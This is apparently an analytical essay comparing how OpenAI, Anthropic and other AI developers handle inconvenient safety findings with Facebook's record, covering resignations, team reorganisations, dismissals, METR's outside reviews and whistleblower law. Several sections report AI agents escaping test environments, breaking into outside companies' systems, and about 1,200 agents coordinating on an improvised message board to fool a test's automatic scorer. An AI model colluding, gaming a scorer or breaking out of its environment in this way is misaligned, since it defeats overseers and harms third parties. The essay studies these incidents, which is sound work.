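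Commercial pressure on such decisions may be growing. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reported that she compared the company's path to Facebook's and argued that it was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and would not let them influence answers. Hitzig was making a prediction and did not claim that the company had hidden a result. Her concern is still reasonable, because advertising makes each extra visit worth more and a flattering chatbot may well get more visits.

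### Economic research at OpenAI

The accusation closest to suppression concerns OpenAI's economists. In late 2025 WIRED reported, citing four sources, that the company had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects, such as data on the jobs it might replace. At least two members of the economic research team had left. One was Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to his METR staff page, he worked at Facebook as an economist and data scientist before he joined OpenAI.

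News accounts differ on how strong a claim Cunningham made in his farewell message. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that he wrote that the team was more or less working as the company's advocacy arm. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes a tension between serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm". The milder version is safer to rely on, since someone could feel that tension on a team that still published honest work.

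The complaint carries some weight because Aaron Chatterji, the chief economist who managed the research, reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control. Facebook's content rules were similarly written by staff who answered to its head of public policy. Chatterji's team had recently published a finding that AI could save an average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, the sort of result a global affairs department would want.

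OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025), an opinionated article that quotes WIRED's summary. The reply does little to resolve the dispute, because the economists' complaint could be true even if the team's scope had widened. But these accounts do not identify any study that OpenAI refused to release. With Project Mercury, by contrast, plaintiffs could cite the pilot's results and quote staff arguing about what those results meant. The evidence against OpenAI supports the claim that some economists felt discouraged, but does not establish that executives suppressed a result.

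When Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, left the company in 2024, he wrote under his own name that he had found it hard to publish on everything important to him because OpenAI was so prominent and reviewed its outputs from so many angles. This supports the economists' account of a restrictive review process, but it does not show that the process was harder on bad news than on good news.

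OpenAI has since published some economic results that were unfavorable to its business. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI report had found no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee, and that usage within businesses had "completely flatlined" from about October to December 2025. OpenAI sells AI to businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so both results could have cost it money. It published them anyway, though its finance chief, Sarah Friar, drew attention to a more favorable finding, that employees early in their careers used AI the most. Facebook's head of research had similarly opened her post about Instagram with the girls who said the app helped them.

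The report came out after the criticism, so it can't show how the company treated such findings in 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI also started an Economic Research Exchange for selected outside researchers, which it presented as a way to support rigorous work on AI's economic effects (OpenAI, 2026). Its value as a safeguard will depend on whether participants can publish results that the company dislikes, a right that the academics who ran Facebook's 2020 election trials had in writing.

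### Closed and reorganised teams at OpenAI

OpenAI has closed or rearranged so many safety groups that people often cite them together as a single pattern. The groups had quite different jobs:

| Team | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI far more capable than people | Closed in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for human-level AI | Closed in October 2024 |
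| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity | Closed in early 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks | Work divided by subject in July 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding it |

Jan Leike, who helped lead Superalignment, said as he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left a month earlier, estimated in an interview with Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of human-level AI and that only about 16 remained. He thought people were individually giving up. Some of those who left continued the work elsewhere, so the field kept their expertise. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike and John Schulman, a co-founder, went to Anthropic, and that Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, founded his own company.

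OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed when its leader, Brundage, resigned. Rosie Campbell, a close colleague, left soon afterwards and told staff that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her, as quoted in Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*. She and Leike both complained about the company's priorities, but neither alleged in these statements that OpenAI had hidden a specific result.

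OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in 2024 to promote the company's mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven people all moved to other teams, while its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The team's end matters less than its name suggests, because a team that promotes the mission is less likely than one that tests models to produce a finding that could stop a launch.

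The changes of July 2026 mattered more because they affected the people who did that testing. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, had been responsible for aligning models and evaluating their dangerous capabilities. When he left, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

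A good argument for this arrangement is that safety staff who work closely with the people training a model can influence it early, when it is easy to change. Facebook placed its integrity staff near the News Feed engineers for much the same reason. But one executive then becomes responsible for both the progress of the models and the findings that might delay them. That executive may settle a disagreement between the two teams without the chief executive hearing of it, whereas it would have to reach the chief executive if safety reported there separately.

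The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness at the end of that month and gave responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's denial the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

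The two sides mostly agree about who does what, but disagree about whether to call it the end of a team. Facebook also defended breaking up Civic Integrity by saying the work would continue, which was partly true. Whether anyone at OpenAI still combines the separate assessments matters more than what the change is called. A model's cyber and self-improvement risks might each be tolerable alone, but the model would be dangerous if it could use one ability to extend the other. Constantin concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. If OpenAI's description is right, Jain should have it, though one manager with several subject leads may have less time to put it together than a dedicated team would.

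The reorganisation came weeks after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked another company. The timing looks bad, but it fits two explanations. Executives may have wanted less trouble from the Preparedness team before a share sale, or they may have decided that the old structure had failed. Nobody has reported that executives wanted to suppress a finding by the team, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

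### The dismissals of October 2026

The attack itself led to a more serious dispute. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had left a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its own investigation of the attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets out what each of them said about the reason:

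- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
- Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

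OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI did not disclose which information it meant.

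Both sides could be telling the truth about Korbak. He may have broken a written policy by sharing something with METR. If so, the important question is whether METR needed it for the job OpenAI had given it. A rule that stops an investigator from seeing trade secrets is normal, but it could also stop the investigator from learning what went wrong.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models easy to monitor. The researchers said in their joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, but OpenAI may simply have disagreed about what counted as sensitive. The three also denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, to The Information, which published an article on the subject on 1 September.

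Even on the researchers' account, the dismissals did not suppress METR's findings about the attack, because METR had already published them. The greater danger is to later investigations, because employees who saw a security guard walk Korbak out of the building may now tell METR less. The researchers warned of this effect in their letter, and feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or to limit what outside auditors could see. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it.

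Facebook's reason for dismissing Sophie Zhang was at least partly credible, because she conceded that she had been underperforming. The OpenAI researchers have made no similar concession, and OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its accusation. It may have good reasons not to, since publication could reveal the information it wanted to protect. But it could let its safety oversight groups, to which the researchers addressed their letter, examine the messages in private.

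### Anthropic and its critics

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their company as more careful. For years it largely avoided public criticism from departing staff. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned and warned in a letter that the "world is in peril" from AI and several other crises. He also said he was proud of his work at the company, according to Global News. His letter is evidence of how he felt, but it has little bearing on how Anthropic treated any particular result.

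Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither was "acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risk but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up that money makes self-interest a less likely explanation for what he said, though it does not make him right.

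Coxon is less like Frances Haugen than the label "whistleblower" suggests, because he did not publish a hidden study. He complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, not that it was fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, he said it was more likely than not that people would lose control of AI, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). His job gave him a close view of how fast the models were improving, but no way to measure the probability of extinction.

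Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that senior employees were the most worried, and that developers kept going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

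Hubinger's percentage is a personal guess, and other researchers put the risk close to zero. His remark about the missing plan deserves more weight because making such a plan is his team's job. Facebook's executives reassured the public while their own researchers reported harm, whereas Anthropic apparently let two team leaders contradict any such reassurance under their own names. But Anthropic kept building more powerful models, so openness about the problem alone did not change what its executives did.

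Anthropic had not officially responded to Coxon's resignation when The Next Web published its article. The company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press). Within days of the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed that AI development needed to slow down, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

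Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to abandon a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy gives critics a stronger argument than either resignation does. The policy ties the company's safety measures to its models' abilities. The Next Web calls the commitment unilateral, meaning that it did not depend on what rivals did. Such promises matter because a company makes them before it knows which results will be inconvenient. Once it drops one, executives have more freedom to decide how to respond to a bad result after seeing what they would have to give up. Anthropic could answer that a promise kept by only one company may just give the lead to a less careful competitor, which is the reasoning Coxon objected to.

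### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The evidence about the other large developers is much thinner. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, confirmed that he would attend the New York hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Former employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic told the council that the companies had a reckless culture and were racing to build technology they did not know how to control. Their testimony was about how people worked, and the published accounts of it do not describe a particular finding that Google DeepMind ignored.

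Google and Meta sent policy staff to the hearing, who, like the representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic, stressed their companies' focus on safety. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know the number and didn't think it mattered whether it was 1% or 20%, because no such risk was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer also said companies should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. That standard is demanding and hard to reconcile with Hubinger's view that a plan for superintelligence does not yet exist.

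xAI, Musk's AI company, had lost half of its founding members by February 2026, Tech Brew reported. Founders leave companies for many reasons, and their departure says nothing about safety research unless they connect the two. The council later subpoenaed the AI division of SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, after it failed to respond to requests to appear. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to come only after a warning that they might receive subpoenas too, while Meta had agreed earlier.

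The companies with the fewest scandals do not necessarily treat unwelcome findings best, since a developer with no safety researchers would have no resignations among them. Zuckerberg complained in 2021 that rivals escaped criticism by not studying the harm they did, and the same could be true of AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of this record partly because their staff speak out and the companies publish research.

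Other staff have also raised concerns. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of several AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan, writing in September, put the number of signatories above 1,300 and included senior researchers at Meta among them. Fortune counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023. Unlike an anonymous leak, the letter came partly from people who could act on its warning.

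### Costly findings that the companies published

AI developers have also announced results that made them look bad. About a week apart in summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's models had accessed systems at three organisations. These announcements alarmed the public while both companies were preparing to sell shares.

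A company deserves more credit for publishing a finding that it could have kept secret. These incidents had victims outside the companies who might have noticed the intrusion and announced it first, so silence would have been risky as well as wrong. But OpenAI went further than disclosure required when it brought in METR, which published its own account.

The responses to the incidents are harder to assess because accounts of them differ. Huamani reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections. Nolan reports that they took steps to pause training. Pausing training would set an AI company back much more, because it delays the next product, while pausing a hazardous test mostly delays information about the current one. Whatever OpenAI paused, it told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than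 Astra. It apparently saw the incident as a reason to change how it tested models, but not to stop building stronger ones.

Anthropic could more easily have kept quiet about misuse of its products, since only the company and the users involved were likely to know about it. In September 2026 it said it had blocked several accounts that had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). The announcement showed that its models might be useful to dangerous people, but it was also partly good publicity because it showed that the company was watching and had acted. OpenAI's figures on revenue and flat business usage were less dramatic but offered no such benefit, so they are arguably better evidence that OpenAI will publish something against its interests.

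A US company also has a legal reason to be candid when it goes public, because it has to describe its main risks to investors. Anthropic warned in its filing that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity", The Straits Times reported. Facebook's researchers could embarrass their employer by writing that its product harmed people, whereas Anthropic has put a much more extreme warning in its own prospectus. The warning also helps protect the company from investors who might later claim they weren't told about the risk.

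## How far the Facebook case applies to AI developers

People who have worked on safety at social media companies often warn that AI developers are repeating their old employers' mistakes. The Integrity Institute's *Building Integrity into AI Systems* argues that many obstacles to safe AI are ones integrity workers have faced for years. Antonina Vykhrest, who once worked on TikTok's safety teams, argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025) that adding safety after a launch costs far more and works less well than building it in.

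These writers have a professional interest in believing that their experience transfers to AI. They mostly discuss product design and say less about what happens to an awkward finding inside a company. Facebook and AI developers are much more alike at some stages of that process than at others.

### Measuring the harm

The Facebook case applies well to AI developers when the harm is to ordinary users. Facebook could count sessions exactly but had to estimate how much hate speech it had missed. Similarly, a company that sells a chatbot knows how many people subscribe and how often they return, but it has only rough ways to tell whether the chatbot is making some of them lonelier or more deluded. When OpenAI launched its flattering version of GPT-4o, it had data on how many people liked the answers but no test for flattery.

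The Facebook case applies less well to dangerous abilities, such as an AI model's ability to help build a more powerful successor. A high score on a test of AI research is both a warning to safety staff and a selling point, so the company has a commercial reason to measure this ability carefully. Facebook had no similar reason to measure hate speech carefully, because more accurate counts did not help it sell advertisements.

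Even careful measurement leaves a lot of room for argument. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit tried to work out how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It used a score that combines many benchmarks and compared two rates:

acceleration = growth in the score since October 2025 ÷ growth from March 2024 to October 2025

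Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the old rate of progress, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. At 1.9, a year brings about 23 months of progress at the old rate. At 1.1 it brings 13 months, which few people would call alarming, and at 2.9 it brings almost three years. METR settled on roughly two after considering other evidence, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

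*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Someone who had only those polls would have badly overestimated how much the company as a whole had sped up. The employees could still have been right about their own work, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may wait days for a training run.

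The largest difference at this stage is that some AI findings are predictions. Facebook's researchers studied posts that people had already seen and teenagers who already felt bad. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Nobody can check that until the year is over. If Zuckerberg had doubted the first test of downstream MSI, he could have ordered a larger one. An executive who doubts that a model two generations away will escape human control can't order such a test, and can always say that there isn't enough evidence yet.

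Forecasts are also easier to publish than findings of present harm. Anthropic can warn that AI may threaten humanity without admitting that it has hurt anyone. A company's willingness to issue such warnings is therefore weak evidence that it would publish a study showing its current product harms some users.

### Reporting it upward

Internal findings reached the top of Facebook on several occasions. Stepanov took the downstream MSI proposal to Zuckerberg, Zuckerberg heard the argument over Sparing Sharing, and a presentation to him cited the Instagram research. The weaker point was the review before proposals reached him, because the reviewers on Kaplan's staff also had to maintain good relations with governments.

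AI developers have some similar arrangements. OpenAI's economists worked under its head of global affairs, and its safety teams now answer to an executive who is also responsible for research. Outside advisers don't necessarily make up for this. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) note that OpenAI's mental health council was "non-binding" and that all but one of its members were based in North America, although the company's products were available in more than 150 countries. Carozza and Nossel both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, which may be why they credit Meta so generously for having one. Unlike OpenAI's council, though, the Board can overrule the company on individual posts.

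A few leaders have the final say at both Facebook and AI developers, but their boards' power to remove them differs. Nobody, including Facebook's directors, could have removed Zuckerberg without his consent. OpenAI's board was able to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

The better argument that AI developers differ from Facebook is that their employees who worry about AI risk are often senior. OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic were among the more than 1,100 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter. Facebook's integrity staff depended heavily on one sympathetic executive, Chris Cox. A worrying result at an AI company probably passes through fewer people before it reaches someone senior who takes it seriously.

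If executives at AI developers already share their researchers' worry and have decided to continue anyway, another alarming result may not change their minds. Facebook's researchers could at least imagine that Zuckerberg would act differently once he saw the data.

### Acting on it

Facebook generally launched a safer ranking only if engagement held up. Critics say that AI developers reduce risks only if they can do so without falling behind rivals. No company has published such a rule, but Jacob Coxon meant something close to it when he said that Anthropic was locked in a race.

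If that is the rule, it may be harder to relax than Facebook's. Zuckerberg could have accepted fewer comments and reshares on his own authority, and he eventually did for political posts. If one AI developer stops by itself, a competitor may build the same model a few months later. This difficulty is real, but it also gives every company in the race a very convenient excuse to continue, because each can cite the others.

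There are signs that AI developers will sometimes restrain themselves. In November 2026 David Reed, a British MP, asked ministers about Anthropic's "decision … to pause the release of its next frontier AI model". A voluntary pause would be better evidence of restraint than anything in Facebook's record on ranking. But the government's answer, printed in Reed and Elmore's *USA* (2026), did not confirm the pause, and a company can also delay a release for commercial reasons. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, wrote in December that the company had "begun taking voluntary steps" towards the legislation its chief executive wants, which would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

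How an AI developer uses its computers would be better evidence of its priorities than its statements. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. That division is about the closest equivalent to β, the weight that Facebook's departing data scientist gave to harm. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had an ordinary business reason, since it regards information about computing as commercially sensitive, but outsiders still lost the most informative figure about its priorities.

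The law gives AI developers a stronger reason to fix harms to their users than it gives social media companies. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product, and Carozza and Nossel write that legal experts largely agree that Section 230 will not shield the company from liability for that answer the way it does for users' posts. But liability could also discourage a company from studying a harm, as it may have done at Meta.

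### Disclosing it

AI developers differ most from Facebook in what they publish. Facebook published prevalence figures but kept most of its research on ranking and teenagers internal until it was leaked. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, and AI developers commonly release a "system card" of test results when they launch a model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had expected little from these reports but changed his mind. He found that the August 2026 edition contained a lot of new information, "some of it rather alarming", that Anthropic did not have to disclose. His change of mind assumed that the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

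Vykhrest thinks disclosure is in a company's own interest, because minimising problems to avoid liability "inevitably backfires". "Inevitably" is too strong, because she is reasoning from secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many stayed secret.

Companies write the risk reports about themselves, a weakness that Facebook's prevalence figures shared. METR's reviews of several reports therefore matter a great deal. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

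The August report is a more revealing case because METR read both versions of it. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

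The public sentence was literally true on Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set itself for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

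In 2021, Adam Mosseri told reporters that Instagram's effect on teenagers was probably "quite small". The public learned about the girls who said otherwise four months later, through a leak. Anthropic's report also left something out, though the omission was smaller, and an organisation that Anthropic had let in corrected it less than three months later. That is a real improvement on Facebook.

### How independent METR's checks are

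METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with to pilot risk assessments. Its terms have varied a lot. For one review of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, saw only the internal report and no other private data. For a check of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch, METR (2026) relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied and ran a few tests of its own. Some of the main engagements of 2026 were:

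| Subject | What METR could see | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, August | About 1,300 transcripts, over six days on site | Set the scope, redact | Excluded several questions; few important redactions |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days with the model | Edit the text | Reviewed the text; METR signed off on the final version |
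| Misalignment risk at Anthropic, October | The internal risk report | Veto or redact | Redacted nothing |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over eleven weeks | Redact anything not public | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The review with the most access to Anthropic produced the report that outsiders can check least. This was partly to be expected, since a reviewer who sees more confidential material has more to redact. Better access for METR therefore does not automatically give the public better evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said the purpose of the arrangement is to let evaluators see what the company can't publish. It gives them "employee-like" access and has them publish their reasoning and conclusions.

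METR protected its credibility by taking no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, and by keeping control of its methods and conclusions. It also had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material, and it did so at the top of the report. Facebook's readers had no such disclosure in 2021 and could not even tell that a study was missing. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and turned it down, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work.

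METR still depends on companies to invite it back, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. The academics who studied Facebook in 2020 also depended on the company for access, but they could publish without its consent.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason if the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, since publishing them would worsen the danger METR was measuring. But a company could give the same reason for withholding anything embarrassing, and readers can't tell which kind of material was removed. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

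Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for METR's full report in November. White (2026) refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, writing that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. That copy would not help rival developers unless somebody leaked it, so Anthropic will need a different argument if it refuses again. It could reasonably say that committees leak, but it has already trusted a METR team with the same material.

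METR's August investigation of OpenAI, conducted with the research group Redwood Research, had a different limitation. It examined how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate test environments used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and some 700 joined the attack. Their most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This was an unusually detailed account of a serious failure, and OpenAI deserves credit for handing over the agents' raw reasoning.

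OpenAI's agreement with the investigators covered only what the agents did, thought and said to each other. It excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. Earlier incidents in training were also out of scope, according to METR's opening statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026). Yet OpenAI had told a security conference that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

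So the investigation could not establish whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the message boards in May and, if so, whom they told and what that person decided. Those questions matter most for a comparison with Facebook. Facebook's internal report on the Stop the Steal groups was similarly good on how the groups grew, but other documents and witnesses revealed what Chakrabarti had proposed and how Rosen had reportedly answered. An outside evaluator who studies only the models can leave the managers' part in a failure unexamined.

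The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. That would help here only if the researchers could also read staff messages, not just the agents' transcripts.

### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and, when they launch a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is very little for companies of this size.

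SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

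These provisions would probably not help someone in Sophie Zhang's position. Her job was to deal with fake likes, and she looked for political manipulation in her spare time, so her counterpart at an AI company might not count as a covered employee. Even if the counterpart were covered, fake supporters of a president would not meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

A counterpart of Frances Haugen at an AI developer would have somewhat better legal protection. If she worked on catastrophic risk and found that her employer's public report contradicted its private one, SB 53 would protect her if she took both to the attorney general, but not if she gave them to a newspaper. The law would not normally cover evidence that a chatbot was making teenagers miserable. Federal securities law already protects people who report suspected violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Haugen's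 lawyers did, but it does not protect leaks to the press either.

SB 53's list of protected recipients also leaves out private evaluators such as METR, which now do much of the checking. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and OpenAI describes that communication as misconduct. Whoever is right, an employee who tells an outside evaluator something the company wanted to keep back can't count on SB 53 for protection.

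The European Union's AI Act is broader in some ways. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These risks include serious harm to public health, fundamental rights and society, which could cover election manipulation or harm to teenagers. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have expressly applied to breaches of the act. They also protect some disclosures to the public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on a report. Someone in Haugen's position in Europe might therefore be able to go to the press legally. The rules may be of little use to an employee in San Francisco, because they work through the national laws of EU members.

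US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security failures or violations of law, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, though such an order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

Rules on reporting incidents have gaps too. Under SB 53, developers must report a model's escape from control if it causes death or injury, or in some cases if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and METR found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, so it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report it. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs another Commons committee, wrote to the minister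 for AI in September to ask what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### Whether the team survives

In its reorganisations, OpenAI moved specialists into larger groups and said the work would continue, as Facebook did when it broke up Civic Integrity. Safety teams at AI developers do have one advantage over Facebook's integrity teams, because some of their research makes the product better. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer and easier to sell, whereas people usually visited Facebook less when their feeds had fewer inflammatory posts.

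That advantage doesn't extend to all of the team's work. If a company moves its safety staff into product groups, their new managers will have good reasons to keep the research that makes models more reliable, but less reason to keep somebody who mainly looks for grounds to delay a launch. The number of people working on "safety" could then rise while the company became less able to produce unwelcome findings.

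Staff who speak openly are some protection against this, but it may not last. In 2025, Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* described how social media companies had cut back their safety work while the people who did it stayed quiet. Casey Newton, who wrote it, had waited more than half a year for a single leader in the field to object in public. Workers told him they feared for their jobs and their safety. Facebook's employees spoke out much more in 2020, when technology companies were still hiring fast. AI researchers can sign open letters partly because rivals would gladly hire them. If that changed, they might become as quiet as Newton's sources.

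Newton also thought that regulation had mixed effects. The EU's Digital Services Act made platforms audit their risks, but he argued that it turned an idealistic profession into "a dull compliance regime". SB 53 could do something similar to AI safety teams. Companies are unlikely to abolish these teams entirely, because they need people to write the documents the law requires. But they can produce those documents with much smaller teams that are less curious than before about problems nobody has asked them to look for.

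### Generalising from one company

All the comparisons so far use one social media company, which was not chosen at random. Facebook is the best-documented case because its staff had wide access to internal research and several were unhappy enough to leak it. Companies that handled their findings well gave employees less reason to leak documents, so their work is probably less visible to outsiders.

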